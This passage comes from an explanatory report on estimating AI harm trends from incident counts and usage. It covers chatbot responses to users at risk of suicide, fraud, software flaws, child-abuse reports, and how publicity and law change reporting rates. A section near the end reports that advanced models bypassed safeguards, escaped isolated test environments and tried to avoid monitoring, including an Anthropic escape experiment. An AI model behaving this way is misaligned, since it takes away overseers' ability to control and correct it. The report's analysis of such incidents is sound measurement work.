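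Jardine ran 1,000 simulations with normally distributed data and another 1,000 with heavy-tailed data, and the reversal appeared readily in both sets. The simulations show that a change in the mix of devices could produce a worsening trend, but not that it did so on the real internet. An analyst would need the number of attacks on each type of device and the number of those devices in use to determine whether it did. Analysts of AI incidents would likewise need separate incident and usage counts for agents and chatbots.

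## Trends where use must be estimated: chatbots and self-harm

Companies that run driverless cars know how many miles the cars have driven, but nobody publishes a complete count of how often people talk to chatbots about suicide. To calculate a rate, analysts have to estimate the number of these conversations from web traffic, user numbers and scattered company disclosures. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and apply it to American users. They estimate that chatbots gave more poor responses in 2025 than in 2024, but that the risk in each conversation fell by almost half.

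### Fixing the question and grading the evidence

The procedure starts with a question that specifies who or what is at risk (the subject), what exposes them to harm (the opportunity), which harmful event to count (the risk event) and over what period (the timeframe). In the chatbot case, the subject is conversations between US users and AI systems, and the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

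In the formula N = E × λ × p, the subject and opportunity define E, and E × λ is the number of risk events. Estimating that number doesn't require the reporting rate p, because the estimate doesn't start from recorded incidents. Incident databases give only a minimum for that number.

The event here is a bad answer, whether or not the user was later harmed. A question about teenagers who died by suicide would be closer to what worries the public, but Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to contain few full matches for it and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or attempted suicides.

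The analyst grades the evidence in four tiers. In tier 1, the analyst takes the figure from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. In tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources. In tier 3, experts give a plausible range. In tier 4, the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts disagree or their range spans more than a factor of 100. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

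Two trends decide the classification:

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use growing | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use shrinking | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is unknown or close to flat, the case is unclassifiable. The grid doesn't include total harm, so a case can count as "mitigating" even when the number of people harmed goes up.

### From weekly users to conversations

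OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply this percentage to an estimate of all American chatbot users, which they get by scaling up ChatGPT's American users according to its share of web traffic.

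| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Of these, in the US (18%) | 25 million | 153 million |
| US weekly users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Users with such conversations each week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |

The months between known figures are filled in with straight lines. Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, a threefold rise.

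The share of poor responses comes from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's default model at the time: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 launched, and 8% from October, after an update.

| Period | Conversations | Poor responses (share) | Poor responses (number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
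| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| 2025 as a whole | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

The rate of poor responses fell from 60% to 33%, while their number rose about 1.7-fold. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the case as mitigating, with medium confidence.

On these inputs, poor responses rose to about 640,000 a month by July 2025, then fell to about 125,000 in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024. The yearly totals don't show this reversal, so someone who read the 1.7-fold rise as a continuing trend would be wrong about the direction at the end of the year. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two periods can't reveal a rise and reversal within one of them.

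### How much rests on one company's tests

The number of poor responses is the number of conversations multiplied by a percentage, so the rate depends almost entirely on the percentages. If the true share of weekly users were 0.30% instead of 0.15%, conversations and poor responses would double in both years, and the rate would still fall from 60% to 33%. If the share had grown over time, say from 0.10% in 2024 to 0.15% in 2025, poor responses would have risen 2.5-fold instead of 1.7-fold, but the fall in the rate would be the same.

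The percentages are much less certain. OpenAI reports that 77% of the August model's responses and 91% of the October model's complied with its guidelines. This implies failure rates of 23% and 9%, close to the estimate's 20% and 8%. For the older GPT-4o, Mengesha and colleagues used simplifying assumptions to reach a 60% failure rate, because OpenAI gave some results only in graphs or as relative changes. They then applied that rate back to January 2024, before GPT-4o came out.

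OpenAI also chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The true share of poor responses in 2024 was therefore probably well below 60%, and the number well below 2.4 million. The trend could still be right. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test cases in both years, there would be 240,000 poor responses in the first year and 400,000 in the second, and the rate would fall by the same proportion as in the tests. This assumes that responses improved as much in ordinary conversations as in the test cases.

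OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides some evidence on this for the October update. It gives scores on narrower tests, which check only whether a response breaks the company's content rules. The failure rates below are 100% minus the published scores.

| Measure of failure | August model | October model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fully compliant, hard self-harm conversations | 23% | 9% | 61% |
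| Breaks content rules, self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Breaks content rules, self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Not fully compliant, live traffic | not given | not given | 65% |

The fall measured in live traffic is close to the fall on the hard conversations, which supports using the test for this step. The step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 matters more for the estimate and has weaker support. When clinicians compared responses to hard self-harm conversations, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, while the estimate assumes a fall of 87%, from 60% to 8%. With the clinicians' figure, the rate for 2025 would be between 43% and 49%, depending on whether the August model was as good as the October one or as bad as GPT-4o. Risk per conversation would still fall, but by about a fifth to a quarter instead of almost half.

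The result also depends on what counts as a poor response. OpenAI counts any response that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines, which is broader than failing to discourage suicide. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. If a sympathetic answer without a helpline number counts as a failure, the rate will be much higher than if only encouraging self-harm counts. Even OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of judgements.

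### Other companies' chatbots

The estimate applies ChatGPT's results to every chatbot, but ChatGPT's share of web traffic fell to around 60% by the end of 2025. If the other chatbots had given poor responses 60% of the time throughout both years, and had about 35% of conversations from August, the combined rate for 2025 would be about 43%, and the number of poor responses would have risen 2.2-fold. The combined rate would have risen only if the other chatbots had become much worse.

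Chatbots differ in how they respond to questions about suicide. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* describes a study that put 30 questions to each of three chatbots 100 times. None directly answered the highest-risk questions, but Claude was more likely overall than ChatGPT to give a direct answer. Companion apps such as Character.AI are a particular concern because they appeal to teenagers and tend to agree with the user. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analyzing them separately.

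The best check on the direction of the trend is a set of tests that the nonprofit Transluce published in August 2026. It tested 77 model variants from several companies, released between May 2024 and July 2026, in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Newer models responded significantly better when the crisis was obvious. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) adds that the models were less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most still helped too readily with related requests such as farewell notes. The improvement therefore wasn't confined to OpenAI, but because the users were simulated, the tests don't show how often real conversations go wrong.

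### What the weights mean

Mengesha and colleagues assume with 95% confidence that each year's number of poor responses is within a factor of two of its estimate, and the number of conversations within a factor of 1.5. A simulation draws many combinations from these ranges and classifies each one. The resulting weights are 58.6% for mitigating (growing use with falling risk per use), 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating (growing use with rising risk per use).

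With these inputs, risk per use falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. To be deliberately cautious, the method subtracts the smaller figure from the larger and classifies only the difference, about 68% of the total. It divides that 68% between falling and rising risk and assigns everything else to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% figure for falling risk is therefore not the probability that risk per use fell.

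The ranges are rough judgements. The simulation draws errors in harm and exposure independently, even though the estimate of poor responses depends on the estimate of conversations. An error in the number of users would change both estimates and cancel out of the rate, but the simulation treats it as uncertainty about the rate. The simulation accounts for doubts about the test scores, which affect the rate directly, only through the factor of two. For driverless cars, where regulators collect crash reports, the same method gives a weight of 91% to use growing while risk falls.

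### The same question put to the incident databases

Mengesha and colleagues also had a language model search the AI Incident Database for relevant events. The model found two entries for 2024, each about one suicide, and 12 for 2025. It estimated 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

That is a rise of at least 5,000-fold, and almost all of it comes from two entries. One concerns a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other assesses chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. A third entry, about a warning from the American Psychological Association, also describes a general pattern. Of the rest, three report safety tests and six describe individual people. Individual cases therefore rose from two to six, which could easily be chance.

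The OpenAI entry also counts exposure as harm. Users who show signs of suicidal thoughts belong in the denominator of the rate, and a harm occurs only if the chatbot responds badly. Mengesha and colleagues say the database figures point in the same direction as their estimate, but this is weak support when so much of the jump comes from a company's decision to publish a statistic.

Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 to 77. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one case in 2024 and three in 2025. Even the highest figure from the AI Incident Database is less than 3% of the estimated 4 million poor responses, so using it as a minimum barely narrows the estimate.

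### Rates that companies publish

OpenAI estimates that these conversations involve 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, though the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These shares are so small that a detector that found every relevant message but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others would double the count of messages. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A change in the figures could therefore come from the detector even if users' behavior stayed the same.

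OpenAI has published relative changes in the quality of responses in live traffic, but no absolute rate. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early measurements from live trials of the two models. On self-harm, one model did about as well as its predecessor and the other did better, both with low statistical confidence. On emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the hard tests but better in live traffic, with high statistical confidence. The tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad responses from older models, and few real conversations are like that.

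Later figures are even harder to turn into a rate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without the starting percentage of safe responses, readers can't tell how much failures fell. They fell by a third if safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, but by three-quarters if safe responses rose from 60% to 90%.

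Anthropic published absolute scores for its Claude models in December 2025, but they come from tests rather than users' conversations. The table shows the share of responses that were not appropriate.

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Longer conversations | 44% | 14% |
| Real conversations resumed midway | 64% | 9% |

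The newer model did better on all three tests, but its failure rate ranged from 1.4% to 14% across them. An analyst who took one company's rate from single messages and another's from long conversations could find a tenfold difference caused only by the choice of test. The third test also starts from conversations that older models sometimes handled badly, so it measures recovery more than ordinary performance.

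### Choosing the unit of exposure

Long conversations go wrong more often than single messages, so the unit used to measure exposure affects the trend in the incident rate as well as its level. In this invented example, 100,000 people talk to a chatbot about suicide each year, and their conversations become longer and more frequent.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 300,000 | 900,000 |
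| Messages | 3 million | 18 million |
| Conversations with a poor response | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Per 1,000 messages | 20 | 5 |
| Per 100 conversations | 20 | 10 |
| Per 100 people | 60 | 90 |

Risk falls by three-quarters per message and by half per conversation, but rises by half per person. All three rates are correct, but a developer comparing two versions of a model would probably want the rate per conversation, while a public health agency would care more about the rate per person. Mengesha and colleagues ask about conversations, but their input counts each user at most once a week, so their estimate would miss the growth if people began to confide in chatbots several times a week instead of once.

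Of the three units of AI use that Santoro considers for healthcare, model outputs are the most detailed, but many are produced in the background, and hospital records can't be used to trace which one contributed to an injury. Patient encounters are the easiest to approximate, but an encounter in which AI drafted a letter would count as much as one in which it shaped the diagnosis. AI-assisted decisions fall between the two, and hospitals could count them if their records flagged each one, which most don't yet do. These decisions seem the most useful unit for judging AI advice, because they are where the advice can change a patient's care. Counting them still wouldn't show that the AI caused an injury, which would require a comparison with unassisted care.

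Counting adopters is a poor substitute for measuring use. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. That figure can hardly grow, but the number of applicants whom AI screens out could multiply without anyone outside the companies noticing.

### Why fraud and cyberattacks resist the method

People are exposed to chatbots through ordinary use, which the companies at least have records of. Fraudsters don't report how many people they approach, and most failed attempts leave no trace, so public data can't provide the denominator for a fraud rate.

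Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, a 1.5-fold rise. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mention AI, though victims may not know that scammers used it. One possible denominator is the roughly 249 million American adults who use the internet. That number has been stable since 2023, so complaints per user would also have risen 1.5-fold. But scam attempts are a better denominator, because each attempt is an opportunity for harm. Detected deepfakes grew fourfold from 2023 to 2024, according to one industry figure. If attempts grew at that pace, complaints per attempt would have fallen by more than 60%. Mengesha and colleagues think the rate probably fell, but they call the case unclassifiable.

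For cyberattacks on large financial firms, even the harm estimate is unreliable. Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches list 117 at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees in one year and 50 in the next, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The drop at large firms probably reflects changes in who contributes data. Successful breaches made up about 87% of the recorded incidents at large firms in the first year and 96% in the second. Attacks are unlikely to succeed that often, so firms probably deal with many failed ones internally and Verizon never receives the data.

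If AI makes scams more convincing, criminals also have a reason to send more of them, so the number of attempts may grow because the risk per attempt has grown. An analyst cannot then treat the growth in attempts as a separate explanation for the growth in harm.

### When total harm matters more

A falling rate is little comfort if more people are harmed, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that harm can be large and growing under a "mitigating" trend. When a chatbot has a huge number of users, even a tiny share of them is a lot of people. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* gives OpenAI's 0.15% as a number of people, and that number will keep rising with the number of users unless the share falls.

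Anyone who has to provide help needs to know the total number of cases. Crisis lines plan for the number of callers, and a company's review team has to handle however many alarming messages arrive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with millions of messages. If the rate of alarming messages halved while use tripled, such a team would still have 50% more of them to review.

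But a company can't judge from the total whether its safeguards work. If the rate had stayed at 60%, the 12 million conversations estimated for 2025 would have produced 7.2 million poor responses instead of 4 million. The new models apparently prevented millions of poor responses, yet the total alone makes 2025 look like a failure. To decide whether to release or withdraw a model, a company needs the rate of poor responses, measured the same way for the old and new versions.

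Parents deciding whether to let a teenager use a chatbot also need a rate, specifically the rate for teenagers, which an average over all users can hide. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media's testers found failures in five areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes another weakness, this one in the alerts meant to reach parents, which a good score for the chatbot's replies would not reveal.

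A regulator considering limits on access needs both figures and a comparison with what people would do without access. Some users might call a helpline or talk to a friend, while others might talk to nobody. Mengesha and colleagues recommend subtracting any harm that AI prevents from the harm it causes, but they don't do this in their chatbot estimate. They count the conversations that went badly and subtract nothing for those in which a chatbot persuaded someone to seek help.

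## How the share of harms that gets reported changes

Anyone who estimates harms from an incident database has to account for the share of harms that gets recorded. The chatbot estimate avoided this by starting from conversations. A database would have 20 entries for a year whether 1,000 harms occurred and it recorded 2% of them, or 200 occurred and it recorded 10%.

A longer series of counts doesn't help distinguish a change in risk per use from a change in the reporting rate. Suppose harms occur independently, with an average of E × λ a year, and each has the same chance p of reaching the database. The number of entries a year then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of E × λ × p. Both cases above have an average of 20, so they give the same probability of any yearly count and the same variation from year to year. If the average later rises to 40, either risk per use or the reporting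 rate may have doubled.

To separate the reporting rate p from the harm rate λ, an analyst needs a set of harms found independently of the database. If a group of hospitals reviewed its files and found 50 injuries involving AI, about one should appear in the database at a reporting rate of 2%, and about five at 10%. Once p and E are known, λ is N / (E × p). One such check estimates p only at a single time, so measuring its trend takes at least two checks, some years apart.

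California's collision records allow this kind of check for driverless cars. The AIID lists only 75 vehicle incidents, so it can include at most about a tenth of the 793 collisions in those records. Few other harms have such a complete official list.

### Overlap between two databases

Two incomplete lists can also give an estimate. Biologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch carries the mark. The method, called capture–recapture, works for incidents if a listing in database A serves as the mark. If A lists n(A) harms, B lists n(B) and m harms appear in both, the estimated total is

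H = n(A) × n(B) / m

Suppose database A lists 120 harms, database B lists 80, and 24 appear in both. A contains 24 of B's 80 entries, or 30%. If harms enter the databases independently, A should also contain about 30% of all harms, so the estimated total is 120 / 0.30 = 400. The two databases together list 176 different harms, so an estimated 224 are missing from both. The standard error of the total is about 61, so the true total could easily be 300 or 500.

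The assumption of independence fails for the AIID and the OECD's monitor, because both rely on the news. In the invented example below, 1,000 harms occur each year. Database A picks up half of those that the press covers, and database B picks up 40% of them.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harms in the news | 200 | 400 |
| Listed in A | 100 | 200 |
| Listed in B | 80 | 160 |
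| Listed in both | 40 | 80 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 400 |

The method estimates only the number of harms in the news, so it misses the other 800 in the first year. When press coverage doubles, the estimate doubles too, even though the number of harms hasn't changed. This is worse for measuring a trend than a constant undercount, because the correction reproduces the error that the analyst wanted to remove.

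Other problems push the estimate up. If one database searches mainly English-language news and the other mainly Chinese, they will share few entries and the estimated total will be too high. Missed matches have the same effect. If the analyst recognises only 30 of the 40 shared harms in the first year, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. Such misses are likely, because Paeth and colleagues found that press reports lack detail.

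A third list helps because the analyst can then model the dependence between each pair of lists. The analyst still can't detect a dependence that all three share, such as a common reliance on newspapers, so insurance claims or court records would make a more useful third list than another news-based database.

### Asking victims directly

Criminologists have long compared police records with surveys of whether people have been victims of crime. These surveys also miss some crimes, but their questions are similar every year, so the share of crimes that people report in them should change slowly.

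In 2014, inspectors estimated that police in England and Wales were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. Police forces tightened their procedures, and recorded violence more than doubled over the next five years. The national crime survey showed no comparable rise, which suggests that changes in recording were a major cause of the increase.

Consumer fraud has a much lower reporting rate. Surveys by the US Federal Trade Commission suggest that only about 5% of victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that rate rose by just five percentage points, to 10%, complaints would double even if the number of victims stayed the same.

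A yearly survey could measure AI scams in the same way but, as with complaints to the FBI, victims may not know that AI was involved. The survey would also measure rare harms poorly. If a harm affects one person in 10,000 each year, a survey of 10,000 people will find about one victim, too few to detect a doubling.

### Late reports

Some harms are missing from incident counts only temporarily, because they are reported late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives a mean delay of 170 days between a vehicle incident and its report. For deepfakes after 2021, the median delay is one day.

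These two figures exaggerate the contrast, because a few very late reports can raise a mean without affecting a median. The paper's delay model for vehicles has parameters of 2.84 and 2.59. If the model is lognormal, as delay models often are, half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, 59% within a month, 74% within three months and 88% within a year.

Epidemiologists correct for such delays by "nowcasting", which means dividing each recent count by the share of reports expected to have arrived by now. The invented counts below use the shares from that curve.

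| Time since the incidents | Recorded so far | Share expected by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18 | 88% | 20 |
| 3 months | 15 | 74% | 20 |
| 1 month | 12 | 59% | 20 |

The corrected counts are flat, although the raw counts appear to fall by a third. Without the correction, recent months will also contain too few vehicle incidents compared with deepfakes, so the mix of harms appears to shift towards deepfakes.

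Nowcasting assumes that future delays will resemble past ones. If journalists or editors become faster, the correction will add incidents that don't exist. Recent delays also look shorter than they are, because the slowest reports haven't arrived yet. The median delay of one day for deepfakes may be too low for that reason, or because people often date a deepfake by the first article about it.

The correction also leaves out harms that never reach the press. A delay measured only up to the first news report misses the time an incident then waits for an editor to add it to the database. That can take years, as with the wrongful arrest in Maryland that took five years to get an AIID number.

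### Reports that follow publicity

Drug regulators collect reports of side effects from doctors and patients, and a news story can sharply increase the number they receive. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about a thyroid medicine in 30 years. In 2007 the manufacturer changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same, and the press covered patients' complaints. The centre then received more than 1,400 reports in 18 months. Some patients probably did feel worse, but a roughly 2,000-fold rise in the monthly rate can't measure a change in the tablet's effects.

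AI incident databases can themselves create publicity. Atherton wrote in one of the AIID's roundups that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, the Guardian published an article on "industrial scale" deepfake fraud that presented the roundup as a study. Readers may recognise their own experience in such an article and report it, and other journalists may look for similar cases. The AIID would then record more fraud partly because of the publicity from its own roundup.

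For driverless cars, the same paper assumes that surges in media attention are too short to bias reporting systematically. The Cruise case is some reason to doubt this, because the AIID's count stayed high for months after the company stopped driving.

An analyst can look for signs that publicity has raised the share of harms that gets reported. If many of the new reports concern events from before the news story, people are reporting more of what had already happened. Deaths tend to attract attention even without a news story, so a surge in minor cases without more deaths also suggests better reporting, though a new fault that causes only minor harm would produce the same pattern.

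### Changes in collection

The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. ChatGPT appeared that November, and reports surged in 2023. Measuring growth from 2022 would therefore overstate it, because the base is too low. Later additions may have filled in part of the dip in series that date incidents by when they happened.

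Records of software flaws show similar dips. The CVE programme, which inspired the AIID, gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifying number. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, a fall in the number of published flaws often means that staff were ill or on holiday.

That forecast of 66,000 for 2026 was far too low. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws by 13 November, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025 in another tally (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

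A newly recorded flaw has usually been in the program for some time, and the program was just as insecure before anyone found it. Users become safer once they install a fix. In the formula, AI tools raised p, the share of existing flaws that people find and record.

Other changes raised it too. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to organisations clearing backlogs and to closer scrutiny of neglected open-source projects. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, more organisations may also now issue CVE numbers. These changes started before the recent AI tools. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that yearly submissions to the US government's vulnerability database had already risen 263% between 2020 and 2025.

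VulnCheck's evidence for the role of AI also rests partly on judgement. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) could trace only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, about 3% of the number published in the first half of the year, but many finders probably don't mention their tools.

### Are attackers using more flaws?

Flaws that attackers exploit are closer to harm than flaws that researchers find. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws had fallen from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. This supports the view that discovery was growing much faster than attacks.

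The share of published flaws that were exploited was still about 1.4% in November, but a steady share isn't necessarily reassuring. If the number of published flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year and 1,363 by mid-November. If it counted them the same way both times, the pace rose from about 80 a month in the first half to almost 200 a month after that.

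That rise needs checking before anyone treats it as a surge in attacks. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues including VulnCheck's, listed only 674 exploited flaws after eight months, so most of the increase would have to have come in the autumn. Greig reports a smaller rise in Google's data, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about 66% more per month.

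The share of exploited flaws that gets reported can also change. Zero Day Clock assumes that letting more organisations issue CVE numbers did not add to the catalogues of exploited flaws, but Garrity suggests that it did. The number of catalogued flaws rose from 2024, around when companies that protect WordPress websites began numbering many more flaws in WordPress add-ons. Attackers may have exploited such flaws earlier, but the flaws could not be listed without a number.

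Attackers often begin using a flaw months after its publication, which also complicates the comparison, so Garrity compares flaws at the same age. About 200 of those published in the first half of 2026 had been exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. This is the best evidence that the extra flaws had not yet led to more early attacks, but the data end in June, before the largest increase in published flaws.

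### One company's scans

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of online child abuse from American companies and the public. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. The rise from 2024 to 2025 was 22-fold.

According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), Amazon AI Services submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, and none of Amazon's reports contained information that investigators could act on.

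| Type of report in 2025, excluding Amazon AI Services | Number |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Connection with AI, but unclear how it was used | 133,000 |
| Users attempting to generate abuse material from images and prompts | 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated material | 7,000 |
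| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that Amazon checked the data it used to train its AI models against a list of known abuse images. This produced 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon says that none involved AI-generated material and that it deliberately set the scan to report doubtful matches, so many of the reports were false alarms.

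The reporting form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which companies tick for very different reasons. The New York Times reported the half-year total under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, and a press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon as saying it warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the details needed for action. The public did not learn this until January 2026.

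Reports rose even without Amazon's. The other categories add up to about 330,000 reports. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them were among that year's 67,000, other sources filed about 36,000, and their reports then grew about ninefold. Some of that growth may also reflect detection, since OpenAI alone filed 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, but the growth is equally consistent with a rise in abuse.

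The same records also miss many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000, or about one for every 14 that the staff labelled. The total can therefore greatly exaggerate one kind of harm while the companies' labels understate it.

### Incidents inside AI companies

In September 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' most advanced models had bypassed safeguards, left isolated test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. At the time, OpenAI had publicly acknowledged only dozens of cases. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) presented the new figure as a rising "toll".

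The number of incidents that the public knew about had risen. The incidents had occurred over several months, and Axios gives no earlier count made in the same way, so the report doesn't show a trend.

The two numbers count different things, so dividing dozens by tens of thousands, which gives roughly one in a thousand, is not a sound way to estimate the reporting rate. The larger number covers any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. It includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most cases had no known effect on the outside world. Many of the internal cases would not meet the AIID's or the OECD's definition of an incident.

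The internal count also depends on how much a company tests. In one set of experiments, Anthropic designed tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 could not finish without escaping its test environment, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 incidents and a million would produce 15,000. A company that tested more would therefore look more dangerous, even if its model behaved identically. The number of test runs is the exposure for these incidents, and companies could make their counts far more useful by publishing that number too.

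Better monitoring would also raise the count, even if the services themselves didn't change, because it would catch more of the problems that nobody currently notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

The gap matters even though the definitions differ. A case in which an agent reached a real outside system belongs in a public database, and most outsiders learn of such cases only when a company, a victim or a journalist discloses them. If several companies publish their backlogs in the same month, the public count will jump even if their models behave no differently than before.

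### Legal duties to report

New laws could cause a similar jump. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring or medicine, to report "serious incidents". California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues describe the terms of both laws.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
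|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

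SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which adopts California's definition, takes effect in 2027. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Postponement would also delay any jump in European reports. Article 55, which sets a separate duty for the most powerful general-purpose models, has applied since August 2025.

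NCMEC's records illustrate how much a change in the law can increase reporting. The REPORT Act, passed in 2024, widened American platforms' duty to report child sex trafficking. Platforms filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, more than twelve times as many. NCMEC calls this a direct result of the law and thinks the new number gives a more realistic picture of trafficking. Because the old figure was too low, the rise is weak evidence that trafficking became more common.

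Suppose a new AI law raises the reporting rate from 2% to 10% halfway through a four-year series, while the number of harms stays the same. The count rises fivefold when the law takes effect. An analyst who ignores the law and fits an exponential trend to the monthly counts will find apparent growth of about 83% a year. Allowing for a jump on the start date would remove this error if companies complied at once. In practice they may need a year or two to build reporting systems, and the resulting gradual increase in reports would be much harder to distinguish from an increase in harm.

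The AI laws will probably have a smaller effect on public counts than the REPORT Act had on NCMEC's. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reporting duties as narrow and fragmented. The EU doesn't require its authorities to combine or publish the reports, and the American laws cover only a few developers and the most serious events. SB 53 also excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, so it wouldn't cover most of the incidents in the Axios report. Reports to regulators could therefore rise sharply while the AIID's count barely changed, unless journalists learned of the cases.

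Mandatory reports would be most useful as the independent list that capture–recapture needs. Each year, an analyst could check what share of them also appeared in the AIID to see whether p had changed. Regulators would have to release enough detail to match individual cases. SB 53 instead provides for a yearly summary from 2027 with anonymised, combined figures, which will give a total but won't show which incidents the press had missed.

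## Models that correct for use and reporting together

If analysts can measure use and know when a new law or a change of method altered reporting, they can adjust for both in one model of the incident count. Epidemiologists have long used such models to separate the number of cases from the size of the population at risk.

### Building the model

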